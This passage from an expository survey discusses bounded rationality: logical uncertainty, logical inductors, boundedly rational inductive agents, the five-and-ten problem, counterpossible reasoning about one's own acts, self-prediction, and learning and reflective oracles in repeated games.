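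Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, reply that the conditions should be fine enough to capture most of what the person is disposed to do, but coarse enough to describe it systematically. Their example is Jack, who can give his neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name, but not her name when he hears the number. A table for Jack needs two rows, "given a name" and "given a number". We can predict from these that he could address a letter to her but couldn't greet her by name through her door.

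This reply is good but incomplete. Jack's table could turn out to be wrong, unlike a table with a separate row for every observed choice, which predicts nothing. To test it, a modeller should fix the conditions using some of Jack's choices and then predict others. But Elga and Rayo give no exact rule for balancing fit against simplicity, so two modellers could draw up different tables for the same person. Norby is also right that the predictions depend on facts about memory that the theory doesn't supply.

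Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, object that Elga and Rayo's theory still implies logical omniscience within each fragment. Suppose that in a single fragment a student knows some premises and the general rule that whenever "A" and "if A then B" are true, so is "B". Since each fragment is closed under logical consequence, the student knows everything that follows from the premises by that rule, however long the proof. Elga and Rayo could deny that anyone has such general knowledge in a single fragment, but first-year logic students seem to have it. A modeller who only wants to predict the student's bets can leave the general rule out of the table and include just the instances the student has noticed, but this seems wrong as an account of what the student knows.

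The theory also approves of some choices that look like mistakes. Magellan would pay $0.90 for a $1 ticket on "the streets are not parallel" in one condition, and $0.90 for a $1 ticket on "the streets are parallel" in the other. Each purchase follows the rule, but together they lose him $0.80 for certain. Egan gives the example of someone who keeps working because they have forgotten a promise to collect their children from school. Working maximises expected utility given what they have in mind, but they should have remembered the promise. Elga and Rayo hold that rationality often requires people to think in ways that make their beliefs more unified, which Magellan could do by drawing a map.

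## Learning logical facts while having to choose

Watson had time to find the contradiction in Moriarty's sentence before betting, because finding it takes only a few steps. But nobody has time to compute the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. An agent offered a bet on this digit has to choose without knowing it, though it should get better at such bets if it meets many of them. It needs probabilities for mathematical claims it hasn't settled, a way to improve those probabilities, and a rule for acting in the meantime.

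### The limit on computable beliefs

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that any program that accepts or rejects every sentence of arithmetic will either contradict itself or reject something that follows from the axioms.

Probabilities might seem to avoid this problem, since an agent can give 0.5 to a sentence it can't settle. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that they don't. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and let P assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic. Consider two conditions:

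- If PA proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

No computable function satisfies both, where "computable" means that a program can calculate P(φ) to any desired accuracy. Given such a function, a program could build a theory by going through the sentences in order and adding either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the probability that everything added so far is true above zero. At least one of the two choices always does this, and the program could find one by calculating both probabilities more and more accurately until one was clearly positive. The result would be a computable, complete and consistent theory containing PA, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

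A computable agent that gives every sentence a probability must therefore doubt some theorem or break the addition rule somewhere, however much time it has. Betting on a digit of π is a different problem, because a program can eventually compute any digit and the only difficulty is that the agent must bet before the program finishes.

A program can satisfy both conditions in the limit. For each sentence φ, it produces a series of guesses that converges to P(φ), but we can't tell from the program how close the latest guess is. It can't even produce lower bounds that rise to the right value for every sentence. Since P(φ) and P(not-φ) add up to 1, such bounds on both would make P(φ) computable, which it is not. Mercier and colleagues consider beliefs of this kind useless to finite beings. They point out that statisticians also rely on results about limits, but usually know how fast their estimates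 converge.

### Garber's sentence "H implies E"

An agent might at least be able to learn one logical fact at a time. Garber proposed a way to do this in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), to solve a puzzle that Clark Glymour had raised. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. If E is the evidence and H the theory, the astronomers already had P(E) = 1, so P(H | E) = P(H) and the orbit could not support the theory. Yet physicists thought it supported the theory strongly.

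Garber answers that the physicists learned in 1915 that H implies E. He treats "H implies E" as a sentence with no internal structure, so that an agent can be unsure of it and conditionalise on it once someone finds the proof. Suppose an agent gives H a probability of 0.3, and gives "H implies E" a probability of 0.5 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. After the agent learns that H implies E, its probability for H rises to 0.15/0.29, or about 0.52.

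Garber also requires the new sentence to behave like an implication, in that an agent certain of both H and "H implies E" must be certain of E. But an agent that is already certain of E meets this requirement whatever its other probabilities are. If we swap the 0.5 and the 0.2, learning the implication lowers the probability of H to about 0.15. So the proposal allows an agent to learn logical facts, but it doesn't determine whether learning the implication should raise or lower the probability of H. Later philosophers extended the idea to theories that explain the evidence without strictly implying it, and *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

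The proposal also contains no guidance on how probable an unproved implication is, which someone betting on a digit needs to know.

### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) derives such probabilities from a condition on betting. On each day n, a reasoner publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 for every sentence φ, and must buy or sell shares in φ at that price. A share pays $1 if φ is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. By day n, for example, the list might contain everything PA proves in at most n characters.

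A *trader* is a program that takes the prices up to day n as input and outputs how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The trader has a net worth under each labelling of sentences as true or false that respects "not", "and" and "or" and agrees with the list so far. Early on, many of these labellings are impossible states, because the list doesn't yet contain the theorems that would rule them out. The trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all such labellings, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits them.

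Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. The trader risked only $4.50 before then, and it gains 50 cents every day forever, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle, even without knowing what they mean. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every labelling that remains once "φ or ψ" is on the list.

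The criterion is much weaker than requiring that an agent never accept a sure loss. It permits any finite loss, and any loss that an efficient program couldn't find.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor for any such list. The program goes through all efficient traders, adding one each day. It gives each trader a range of budgets and scales down its trades so that the trader can't lose more than its budget. It combines all the traders into one, with weights that shrink so quickly that the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. Each day the program therefore looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

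Such prices always exist because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys a sentence at a low price and sells it at a high one therefore does neither at some price in between.

### What the prices learn

The guarantees all have the same kind of proof. If the prices lacked a desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit them, but by definition no efficient trader can. For example, the price of every sentence must converge. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high.

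The limiting prices obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of 1, so they are an example of the functions that Mercier and colleagues describe, which a program can approach but not compute. A sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between $0 and $1.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out that it is easy to get theorems right in the limit, since a reasoner could give every sentence a probability of 0 until someone proves it and 1 afterwards. It is harder to recognise theorems before they are proved. Suppose an efficient program lists the theorems φ₁, φ₂, and so on. Then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability a logical inductor gives φₙ on day n, approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proof of φₙ won't appear until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare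 this to G. H. Hardy, who checked many of Ramanujan's unproved formulas and could come to trust the next one before finding a proof.

Logical inductors also learn how sentences are related. For example, ten sentences on day n might state that a certain remote digit of π is 0, 1, and so on up to 9, where the digit's position grows rapidly with n. Exactly one of these sentences is true, and the sum of their prices approaches $1 long before anyone computes the digit. If no efficient method can pick out cases in which 7s are unusually common or rare, the price of "the digit is 7" approaches 10 cents. Lipman's theory allowed an agent to assign a digit a probability of 1/10 but gave no reason to prefer that number to any other. A logical inductor bases the number on the frequency of true sentences among similar ones.

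Good prices can look miscalibrated for long stretches. Suppose sentences arrive in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit per block determines whether all its sentences are true or all are false. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence as it arrives, but if the fourth block turns out to be true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. The general guarantee of calibration is therefore that if infinitely many sentences in an efficiently generated list have prices near 80 cents, and the proportion of these that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

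### How long the learning takes

These results put almost no constraint on the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. A logical inductor remains one even if all its prices on the first billion days are changed arbitrarily, because no trader can make unlimited gains in a finite time at prices between $0 and $1 without taking unlimited risks.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate when the prices become reliable. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, a day after which the sentence's price must stay above the threshold if the sentence is provable. We could then determine whether a given sentence is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof, and the second looks for a price that is below some threshold after that threshold's deadline. If the sentence has a proof, the first search finds it.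 If not, the price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for every sentence.

Mercier and colleagues' complaint about beliefs that are right only in the limit thus applies to logical inductors too. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use, but hope the method will inspire faster algorithms. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) still lists logical uncertainty as an open problem.

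A logical inductor also doesn't choose anything, including what to compute next. An agent could use the inductor's prices as the probabilities in an expected-utility calculation, but this causes problems when the agent can predict its own act.

### Hypotheses that promise a reward

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead of probabilities. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems, each with a finite list of options. In every round the agent picks an option, states an estimate of the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It doesn't find out what reward the other options would have given, and it cares only about the current round.

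A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent has a list of hypotheses it is willing to consider, such as all programs that run within a certain time. It is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent tests it infinitely often by taking the option it recommends. In these tests, the rewards fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

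An agent can thus ignore a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects only if the actual rewards keep falling short of the prediction. If the rewards are as high as predicted, the agent must raise its estimates to match and then earn rewards that justify them.

Following whichever policy has earned the most in tests can mislead an agent, because the tests can be unfair. Suppose the agent chooses among numbers and receives the number it picks. It tests "take the largest number" when the options are 0.2 and 0.4, and "take the smallest number above one half" when they are 0.6 and 0.9. The first policy earns 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the second looks better. If each hypothesis includes a promised reward, the agent can't go on rejecting "take the largest number", because the promised reward can be 0.9 whenever 0.9 is available, and following the policy will always deliver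 it.

### Betting on digits of π

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure amount or a bet that pays the value of the 2ᵗth binary digit of π. The sure amount is 0.6 in odd rounds and 0.3 in even rounds. Assume that half of these digits are 1s and that the agent can't predict them better than chance. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no proof that the digits are unpredictable in this sense, though they seem to be.

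| Hypothesis recommends | Promise | Average reward in tests | Total reward minus promises after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sure amount | the sure amount | as promised | 0 |
| the digit | 0.49 | 0.5 | about +1 |
| the digit | 0.9 | 0.5 | about −40 |

Following the first hypothesis always yields the promised reward, so from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least 0.6 in odd rounds and 0.3 in even ones. Following the second yields slightly more than promised, so the estimate must also be at least 0.49 in every round. The agent can reject the third, as long as it keeps testing it. These tests need not reduce the agent's reward, because rounds in which it would bet on the digit anyway can count as tests.

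The estimates therefore average at least (0.6 + 0.49)/2 = 0.545, and by the first condition so do the rewards. Further hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this lower bound to 0.55. Always taking the sure amount would earn 0.45 on average, and always betting would earn 0.5. The agent can average 0.55 only by taking the sure amount when it is 0.6 and betting when it is 0.3, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

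The same reasoning applies to a long series of Lipman's boxes, each with a new unpredictable digit and so worth $180 on average. The agent learns to choose $190 in cash over a box, and a box over $100, without needing a list of impossible states.

The agent could also learn whether to compute. If one of its options is to compute the digit and then bet, with the reward reduced to account for the computation, it can learn from experience whether that option is worthwhile. It can do this without first calculating the value of computing, which is the step that led to an endless regress.

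### Building such an agent

Oesterheld and colleagues' agent holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero and receives a small allowance every round. It bids the reward it promises, or its account balance if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money, but its allowance eventually lets it bid enough to be tested again.

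The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, and this is unavoidable. If a hypothesis could work out the agent's choice in time, it could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test the hypothesis and would fail the second condition.

The conditions imply that if an efficient program can identify, in each round, an option and a minimum reward it is guaranteed to give, the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of those minimums. If an option's rewards are unpredictable but have a known average, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that average. So nobody can extract money from the agent indefinitely if it can walk away.

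### Two such agents in a game

When two of these agents play a game against each other, each one's reward depends on what the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate. Here are one player's rewards, using made-up numbers:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.7 | 0 |
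| Defect | 1 | 0.3 |

A player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a *folk theorem*, game theorists' term for a result showing that many outcomes are possible. If a pattern of play gives each player more than it can guarantee itself with a single fixed strategy, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will play as close to that pattern as one likes. Conversely, each agent always averages at least its guaranteed amount in the long run if its hypotheses include a few very simple ones.

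The two agents could therefore cooperate almost all the time. Suppose they both cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate their reward at 0.5. In the other 10%, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.5, while the other chooses the reply worst for the tester. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then earns only 0.3 when tested, so the agent is entitled to reject it. Each agent averages at least 0.63, which is more than its estimate.

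These agents can cooperate even though they care only about the current round. In folk theorems for repeated games, by contrast, players cooperate because they fear being punished later, and some standard models of learning necessarily end in mutual defection.

But the proof depends on a very convenient schedule of tests. A shared random process determines when the agents test hypotheses, and the other rounds don't count. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.6 would keep its promise in 90% of rounds, but the agent tests it only when the other player defects. The theorem also allows unequal outcomes. For example, both players could cooperate in half the rounds, while in the other half the first defects and the second cooperates, giving them average rewards of 0.85 and 0.35. So the theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, but gives little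 reason to expect it.

### A single choice

Neither theory tells someone what to do if they will face only one bet on one digit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could give the best way to use, for example, ten hours of computing time for an arbitrary problem. Their agent has to learn to treat binary digits of π as even bets, but it needn't do so from the start. It may choose arbitrarily badly in any finite number of rounds. It may even keep making mistakes forever if they become rare enough, for instance in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on.

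Learning through the auction can be very slow. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the allowance for hypothesis number i in round t is 1/(t × i²). This rule guarantees that the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most about 0.012 on average over the first 1,000 rounds. But if other hypotheses reliably bid 0.5 and the tenth hypothesis on the list is better, it needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to outbid them. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) shortens the wait to about 660 rounds, but raises the guaranteed limit from about 0.012 to about 0.10. Even with this larger allowance, the thousandth hypothesis would have to wait more than 60 billion rounds.

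Someone with a single bet can still treat it as one of a series. If the bet is that a particular binary digit of π is 1, they might note that about half of the known binary digits are 1s and value the bet at 0.5. This is sensible, but they have to decide for themselves which other bets belong in the series.

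## When the theory also predicts the agent's own choice

A logical inductor puts a price on every sentence, including "this agent will turn down the bet". If the agent knows its own program and has had time to analyse it, that price may be close to $1 before the agent has chosen. To check that turning down the bet is sensible, the agent must then ask what would happen if it took the bet, even though it is almost certain that it won't.

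In Savage's scheme, a theory of the state can't predict the agent's choice, because states describe the world apart from that choice and every act is compatible with every state. Richard Jeffrey instead counted the agent as part of nature. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) adopts this framework, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions. A full description of the world then includes what the agent does. Suppose a complete and consistent theory of such a world implies that the agent turns down the bet. Adding "the agent takes the bet" to the theory produces a contradiction, and everything follows from a contradiction. So the theory implies both that the agent gets rich if it takes the bet and that it is ruined if it takes the bet. Conditional probabilities don't help, because the probability of getting rich given that the agent takes the bet is the probability of both divided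 by the probability of taking it, which is 0/0.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can spoil the easiest of choices. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Let A be the bill it takes and U the amount it ends up with, so that U always equals A. The agent is a program that knows its own code and the rules of its world. It spends a long time searching for proofs in PA, the standard axioms of arithmetic, of sentences of this form:

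"If A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y."

If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect it to take the $10, but consider the following sentence, P:

"If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0."

1. Suppose PA proves P, and the agent searches for long enough to find the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
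3. It therefore ends up with $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. It does not take the $10, so "A = 10" is false. In logic, an if-then sentence with a false first part counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.

So if P is provable, P is true. The four steps to this conclusion use only the agent's code and the rules of its world, so PA can prove it. By Löb's theorem (1955), if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. PA therefore proves P, and an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

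By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P is provable, then P" only for sentences P that it already proves. This is surprising because one might expect PA to prove it for every P. To see why the theorem holds, assume PA proves "if P is provable, then P", and let L be the self-referential sentence "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, then PA proves both L and "L is provable", which together give P. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable". Combined with the assumption, this gives "if L is provable, then P", which is L. So PA proves L, and therefore P.

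The agent's proof is valid, so thinking for longer won't uncover a logical mistake. The agent takes the $5, which makes "if I take the $10, I get nothing" true in the logician's sense of "if". But that sentence is true only because its first part is false, so the agent can't use it to judge what the $10 bill is worth.

An agent that looks for the shortest proofs first and acts on whatever it finds takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that taking the $10 yields $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this depends on the world being simple. In a world harder to predict, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

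It is also not enough for the agent to be slightly unsure what it will do. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path, and goes right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. The left path is worth 5. The right path is worth 10 to a working agent, but a damaged agent that goes right crashes and loses 100. The agent expects to lose 100 given that it goes right, so it keeps going left. The probability of going right is now above zero and the arithmetic is correct, but the agent has estimated the value of going right when damaged, rather than the 10 it would get if it went right while working.

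The agent could instead take a random option now and then, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. (Oesterheld and colleagues' bounded agents also learn about options by testing them.) But an agent that does this won't always take the act that looks best, and it can learn the wrong lesson when other people respond to what they expect of it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might benefit the guard, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but someone disposed to steal would not get the job.

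### Reasoning from impossible suppositions

People sometimes reason sensibly from suppositions that may be impossible. A cryptographer can explain how internet security would fail if P equalled NP, and the explanation would still seem right even if someone proved that P does not equal NP. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) look for a method that would let an agent reason this way about its own acts.

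Soares and Fallenstein's test case is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Causal decision theory treats the other program's act as fixed. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1, so the theory recommends defecting. Many decision theorists accept this recommendation. Soares and Fallenstein object that the programs cannot act differently, so the comparison relies on logically impossible outcomes.

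The first method uses a graph with a node for the program's output, as distinct from what any particular machine does. Arrows run from this node to both players' acts. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a payoff of 2, and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the program should cooperate. The graph can also include an opponent that matches the program's choice 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Cooperating then yields 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a match is above 75%.

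The method changes a program's output without changing the code that determines it, so it has to ignore some logical consequences to avoid contradiction. Drawing the graph is harder, because an agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in another machine, even in a different programming language or in deliberately obscure code. There is also no rule for how changing one program's output should affect programs that only resemble it or predict it imperfectly. In the examples, a person who already understands the situation draws the arrows.

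The second method replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The program lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, and for each act, it checks whether PA proves that if the program outputs this act, the world yields this outcome. It takes the first act for which PA proves this. In the game between identical programs, it finds no proof that either act yields 3, but it finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. The program doesn't need to locate its copies, because the proof accounts for them wherever they are.

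This method can give the wrong answer when it evaluates another program. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the program always outputs Low. PA proves that the program does not output Med, and therefore also proves "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3". If the search reaches Med before High, the method picks Med as the best act.

A program that evaluates itself is safe from this error. Suppose PA proved that the program does not choose Med. PA would then prove that if it chooses Med, it gets 3, the best outcome. The program searches for the best outcome first, so it would choose Med, contradicting the first proof, unless it had already found another act that yields 3. So either it gets 3 anyway or PA has no such proof. A vacuous conditional can only get an act chosen in this search, whereas in the five-and-ten problem it makes the $10 look worthless and the agent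 leaves it.

No computer can run the method, because it requires knowing whether a proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this, since they want a definition of the best act rather than a practical algorithm. More seriously, the method gives up expected utility, because it considers only outcomes that an act provably leads to. If the outcome depends on chance, the program needs the probability of each outcome given each act. When the program is certain not to take an act, that probability is again 0/0. PA may also be too weak to supply the proofs when other agents are searching for proofs about the program.

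A third approach is to have the agent forget some of what it knows about itself. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, an informal proposal on an online forum, would erase enough of this knowledge to make several acts consistent with what remains. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent would remember only that it takes the $5 with some probability p. Its average payoff is then 10 − 5p dollars, which is highest when p is zero, so it should take the $10. The agent gives up having a complete theory of itself, which seems a small loss here. But it must also know what to erase. An agent playing against its twin has to forget the twin's act along with its own, so it must already know which facts depend on its choice. The graph method also left open how the agent would know this.

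### Credences in one's own acts

Some philosophers go further and say the agent should have no credences about what it will do, a view usually summarized by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that someone deciding between red and white wine should not assign a probability to choosing red, although a waiter may assign one.

Spohn argues that an agent doesn't need probabilities for its own acts, since it chooses by comparing what they would lead to. He also argues that these probabilities can't correspond to betting odds, as credences normally do. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* gives an example in which the agent's willingness to bet depends on the gain and not on the odds. Suppose act A is worth 4 less to the agent than act B. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 brings a gain of 5, which is more than 4,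 so the agent should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but brings a gain of only 2, so the agent should decline it and do B.

Rabinowicz replies that the argument assumes the agent is certain to do A after taking the first bet, which is itself a prediction of the agent's own behaviour. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between credences and bets when the bet affects the event. For example, he is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so.

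Levi's main argument rests on the premise that an act is available to an agent only if the agent thinks it might perform that act. An agent that is certain it will choose rationally must, he argues, be certain that it won't choose any inferior act. Only the best acts would then be available, and the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Hájek answers that an agent can be sure it will choose rationally before it has worked out which act is rational. This seems right for any agent that needs to deliberate. A logically omniscient agent would know the best act at once, but as Hájek says, it would then have nothing to deliberate about.

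If an agent has no credence in its own act, and is sure that its twin will do the same as it does, it can have no credence in the twin's act either. The missing credence is also a problem for Jeffrey's theory, which evaluates an act by the probabilities of outcomes given that act, and defines each of these by dividing by the probability of the act. Rabinowicz suggests taking the conditional probabilities as basic instead. An agent could then expect $10 given that it takes the $10 bill without having any credence that it will take it. This also avoids 0/0 when an act has probability 0, but the theory must still specify what the conditional probabilities should be.

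Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, argue that the gaps are harmless. An airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning, and a detective who was 75% sure of the butler's guilt is similarly between credences while thinking over new evidence. They regard the dispute as partly a matter of what one chooses to call a credence. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) instead treats a decision as itself a view of the future, which people can reach from their reasons for acting without first collecting evidence about what they are likely to do.

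Someone modelling a single agent can often stay out of this dispute, because Savage's formula gives the same answer whether or not the agent has credences about its own choice. The dispute matters more when someone else is trying to predict the agent. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a weaker claim, that it is not always possible to predict a free agent's act, even with full information and no randomness in how the agent decides. For example, if an agent always does the opposite of what it is told it will do, no one can correctly tell it what it will do.

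### Players who try to predict each other

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a penny from the second if the coins match, and loses one if they don't. Suppose each player expects the other to repeat their last move, a rule that the encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* traces to Cournot in 1838. If both start with heads, play goes as follows.

| Round | First player | Second player | Winner |
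|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | first |
| 2 | heads | tails | second |
| 3 | tails | tails | first |
| 4 | tails | heads | second |
| 5 | heads | heads | first |

The pattern then repeats. Each player believes that the other always repeats a move, but each changes moves every second round. Each chooses the best act given their beliefs, which makes the other's belief false.

The natural fix is to let the players consider more strategies, such as all those that depend only on the last k rounds. Each player can then learn to predict any opponent who uses such a strategy. But the best reply to these beliefs depends on more than the last k rounds, so each player uses a strategy that the other has ruled out.

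John Nachbar proved that adding strategies cannot solve the problem in general. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, considers the set of strategies that each player thinks the other might use, and shows that in a large class of repeated games no beliefs satisfy three conditions together:

- **Learnability.** If both players use strategies from these sets, each learns to predict how play will continue.
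- **Diversity.** The sets contain simple variants of their members, such as a strategy with heads and tails swapped. For each strategy that randomises, they also contain a similar one that does not.
- **Consistency.** Each player's set contains a best reply to that player's own beliefs.

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, illustrates the idea with matching pennies. Suppose the first player has a best reply, s, that doesn't randomise. The second player could use a strategy, s′, of predicting what s will do each round and showing the opposite. The first player then loses a penny every round, though tossing a coin would break even on average. Because s′ is only a simple variant of s, the diversity condition requires the first player to consider it possible, and learnability requires that they can learn to predict it. But then they would start winning,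 which contradicts s losing every round.

Despite this result, players may still predict each other correctly if their beliefs happen to be compatible from the start, but that assumes some of the coordination that learning was supposed to explain. Norman (2022) weakens the learnability condition so that players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. The conditions can then all hold at once in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games.

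Zambrano (2005), in *An Impossible Trinity for Interactive Epistemology*, finds the same conflict in games played only once. He considers *decision rules*, which specify what a player would do given each set of beliefs the player might have. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, and each assumes that the other's output is fixed, whatever the other believes. Since both maximise profit, each firm's output depends on its beliefs, so neither uses a rule that the other considers possible. If each firm allows for this, its best rule also depends on what it thinks the other believes about it.

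Zambrano's theorem covers games in which neither player has an act that is best whatever the other does. Suppose the sets of rules that the players consider possible are diverse enough, and that for any two opposing rules, each player could have beliefs that anticipate some choice made by the other's rule. Then these sets contain no rational rules. The proof pairs every rule with an "evil twin", an opposing rule that picks the act against which the first rule does worst.

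For example, Ann and Bob get 3 each if both choose C, 1 each if both choose D, and nothing otherwise. Bob follows the rule "choose C whatever you believe". In the rule's evil twin, Ann chooses D. If Bob thinks there is a 4/5 chance that Ann will choose D, his expected payoff is 0.6 from C and 0.8 from D, but he still chooses C because he follows the rule.

Even so, two players can both choose C, each correctly expecting the other to do so. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's act is a best reply to the other's. But if both use rational rules and are certain that Zambrano's conditions hold, each is also wrongly certain that the other is not using a rational rule.

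### Reflective oracles

Nachbar's strategy s′ wins by computing exactly what the opponent will do, which is impossible if the opponent's act is random. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano used this idea to construct *reflective oracles*. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer itself. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

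Consider a program that queries an oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem, of the kind used to show that Nash equilibria exist, to prove that some oracle meets these requirements for all such programs at once.

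In matching pennies, each player can ask whether the other is more likely to show heads than tails, and choose the best reply. Suppose the second player were more likely to show heads. The first would get the answer yes and always show heads, so the second would always show tails, which contradicts the supposition. Supposing tails is more likely leads to a similar contradiction. Both players must therefore show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

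Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied this to learning in 2016. They considered the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy, as well as best replies to beliefs about which strategy in the set the other player is using. Each player can therefore give some probability to the strategy the other is actually using, which game theorists call having a *grain of truth*.

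This solution satisfies learnability and consistency, so by Nachbar's theorem it must fail the diversity condition wherever the theorem applies. It doesn't have a non-random counterpart for every random strategy. Such a counterpart would have to break ties the same way every time, but a program with the oracle can't always distinguish an exact tie from a near one.

Reflective oracles thus give up the assumption that a player's act can be predicted with certainty. They also give up computability, since a program can only approach such an oracle in the limit. Both players also consult the same oracle. In Ann and Bob's game, one oracle leads them both to C and another leads them both to D, so some of the coordination again happens before play begins. An oracle gives an agent the probability of its own act, but not what would follow from a different act. The players don't need this information,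 because the rules specify a payoff for every pair of acts, but an agent reasoning about its own code would.

The forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism as another response to the lack of a grain of truth. Infra-Bayesianism does not require every hypothesis to be complete, so an agent can use a partial model of its opponent, for instance that they show heads at least a third of the time, and assume nothing about the rest of their behaviour.

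## Representing possibilities the agent has not thought of

An agent may not know that a question exists, like a cook who has never wondered whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette. This differs from using a partial model of an opponent, where the agent knows which questions the model leaves open. Economists and logicians have found unawareness hard to represent, because the simplest methods either treat it as a confident belief or leave it out altogether.

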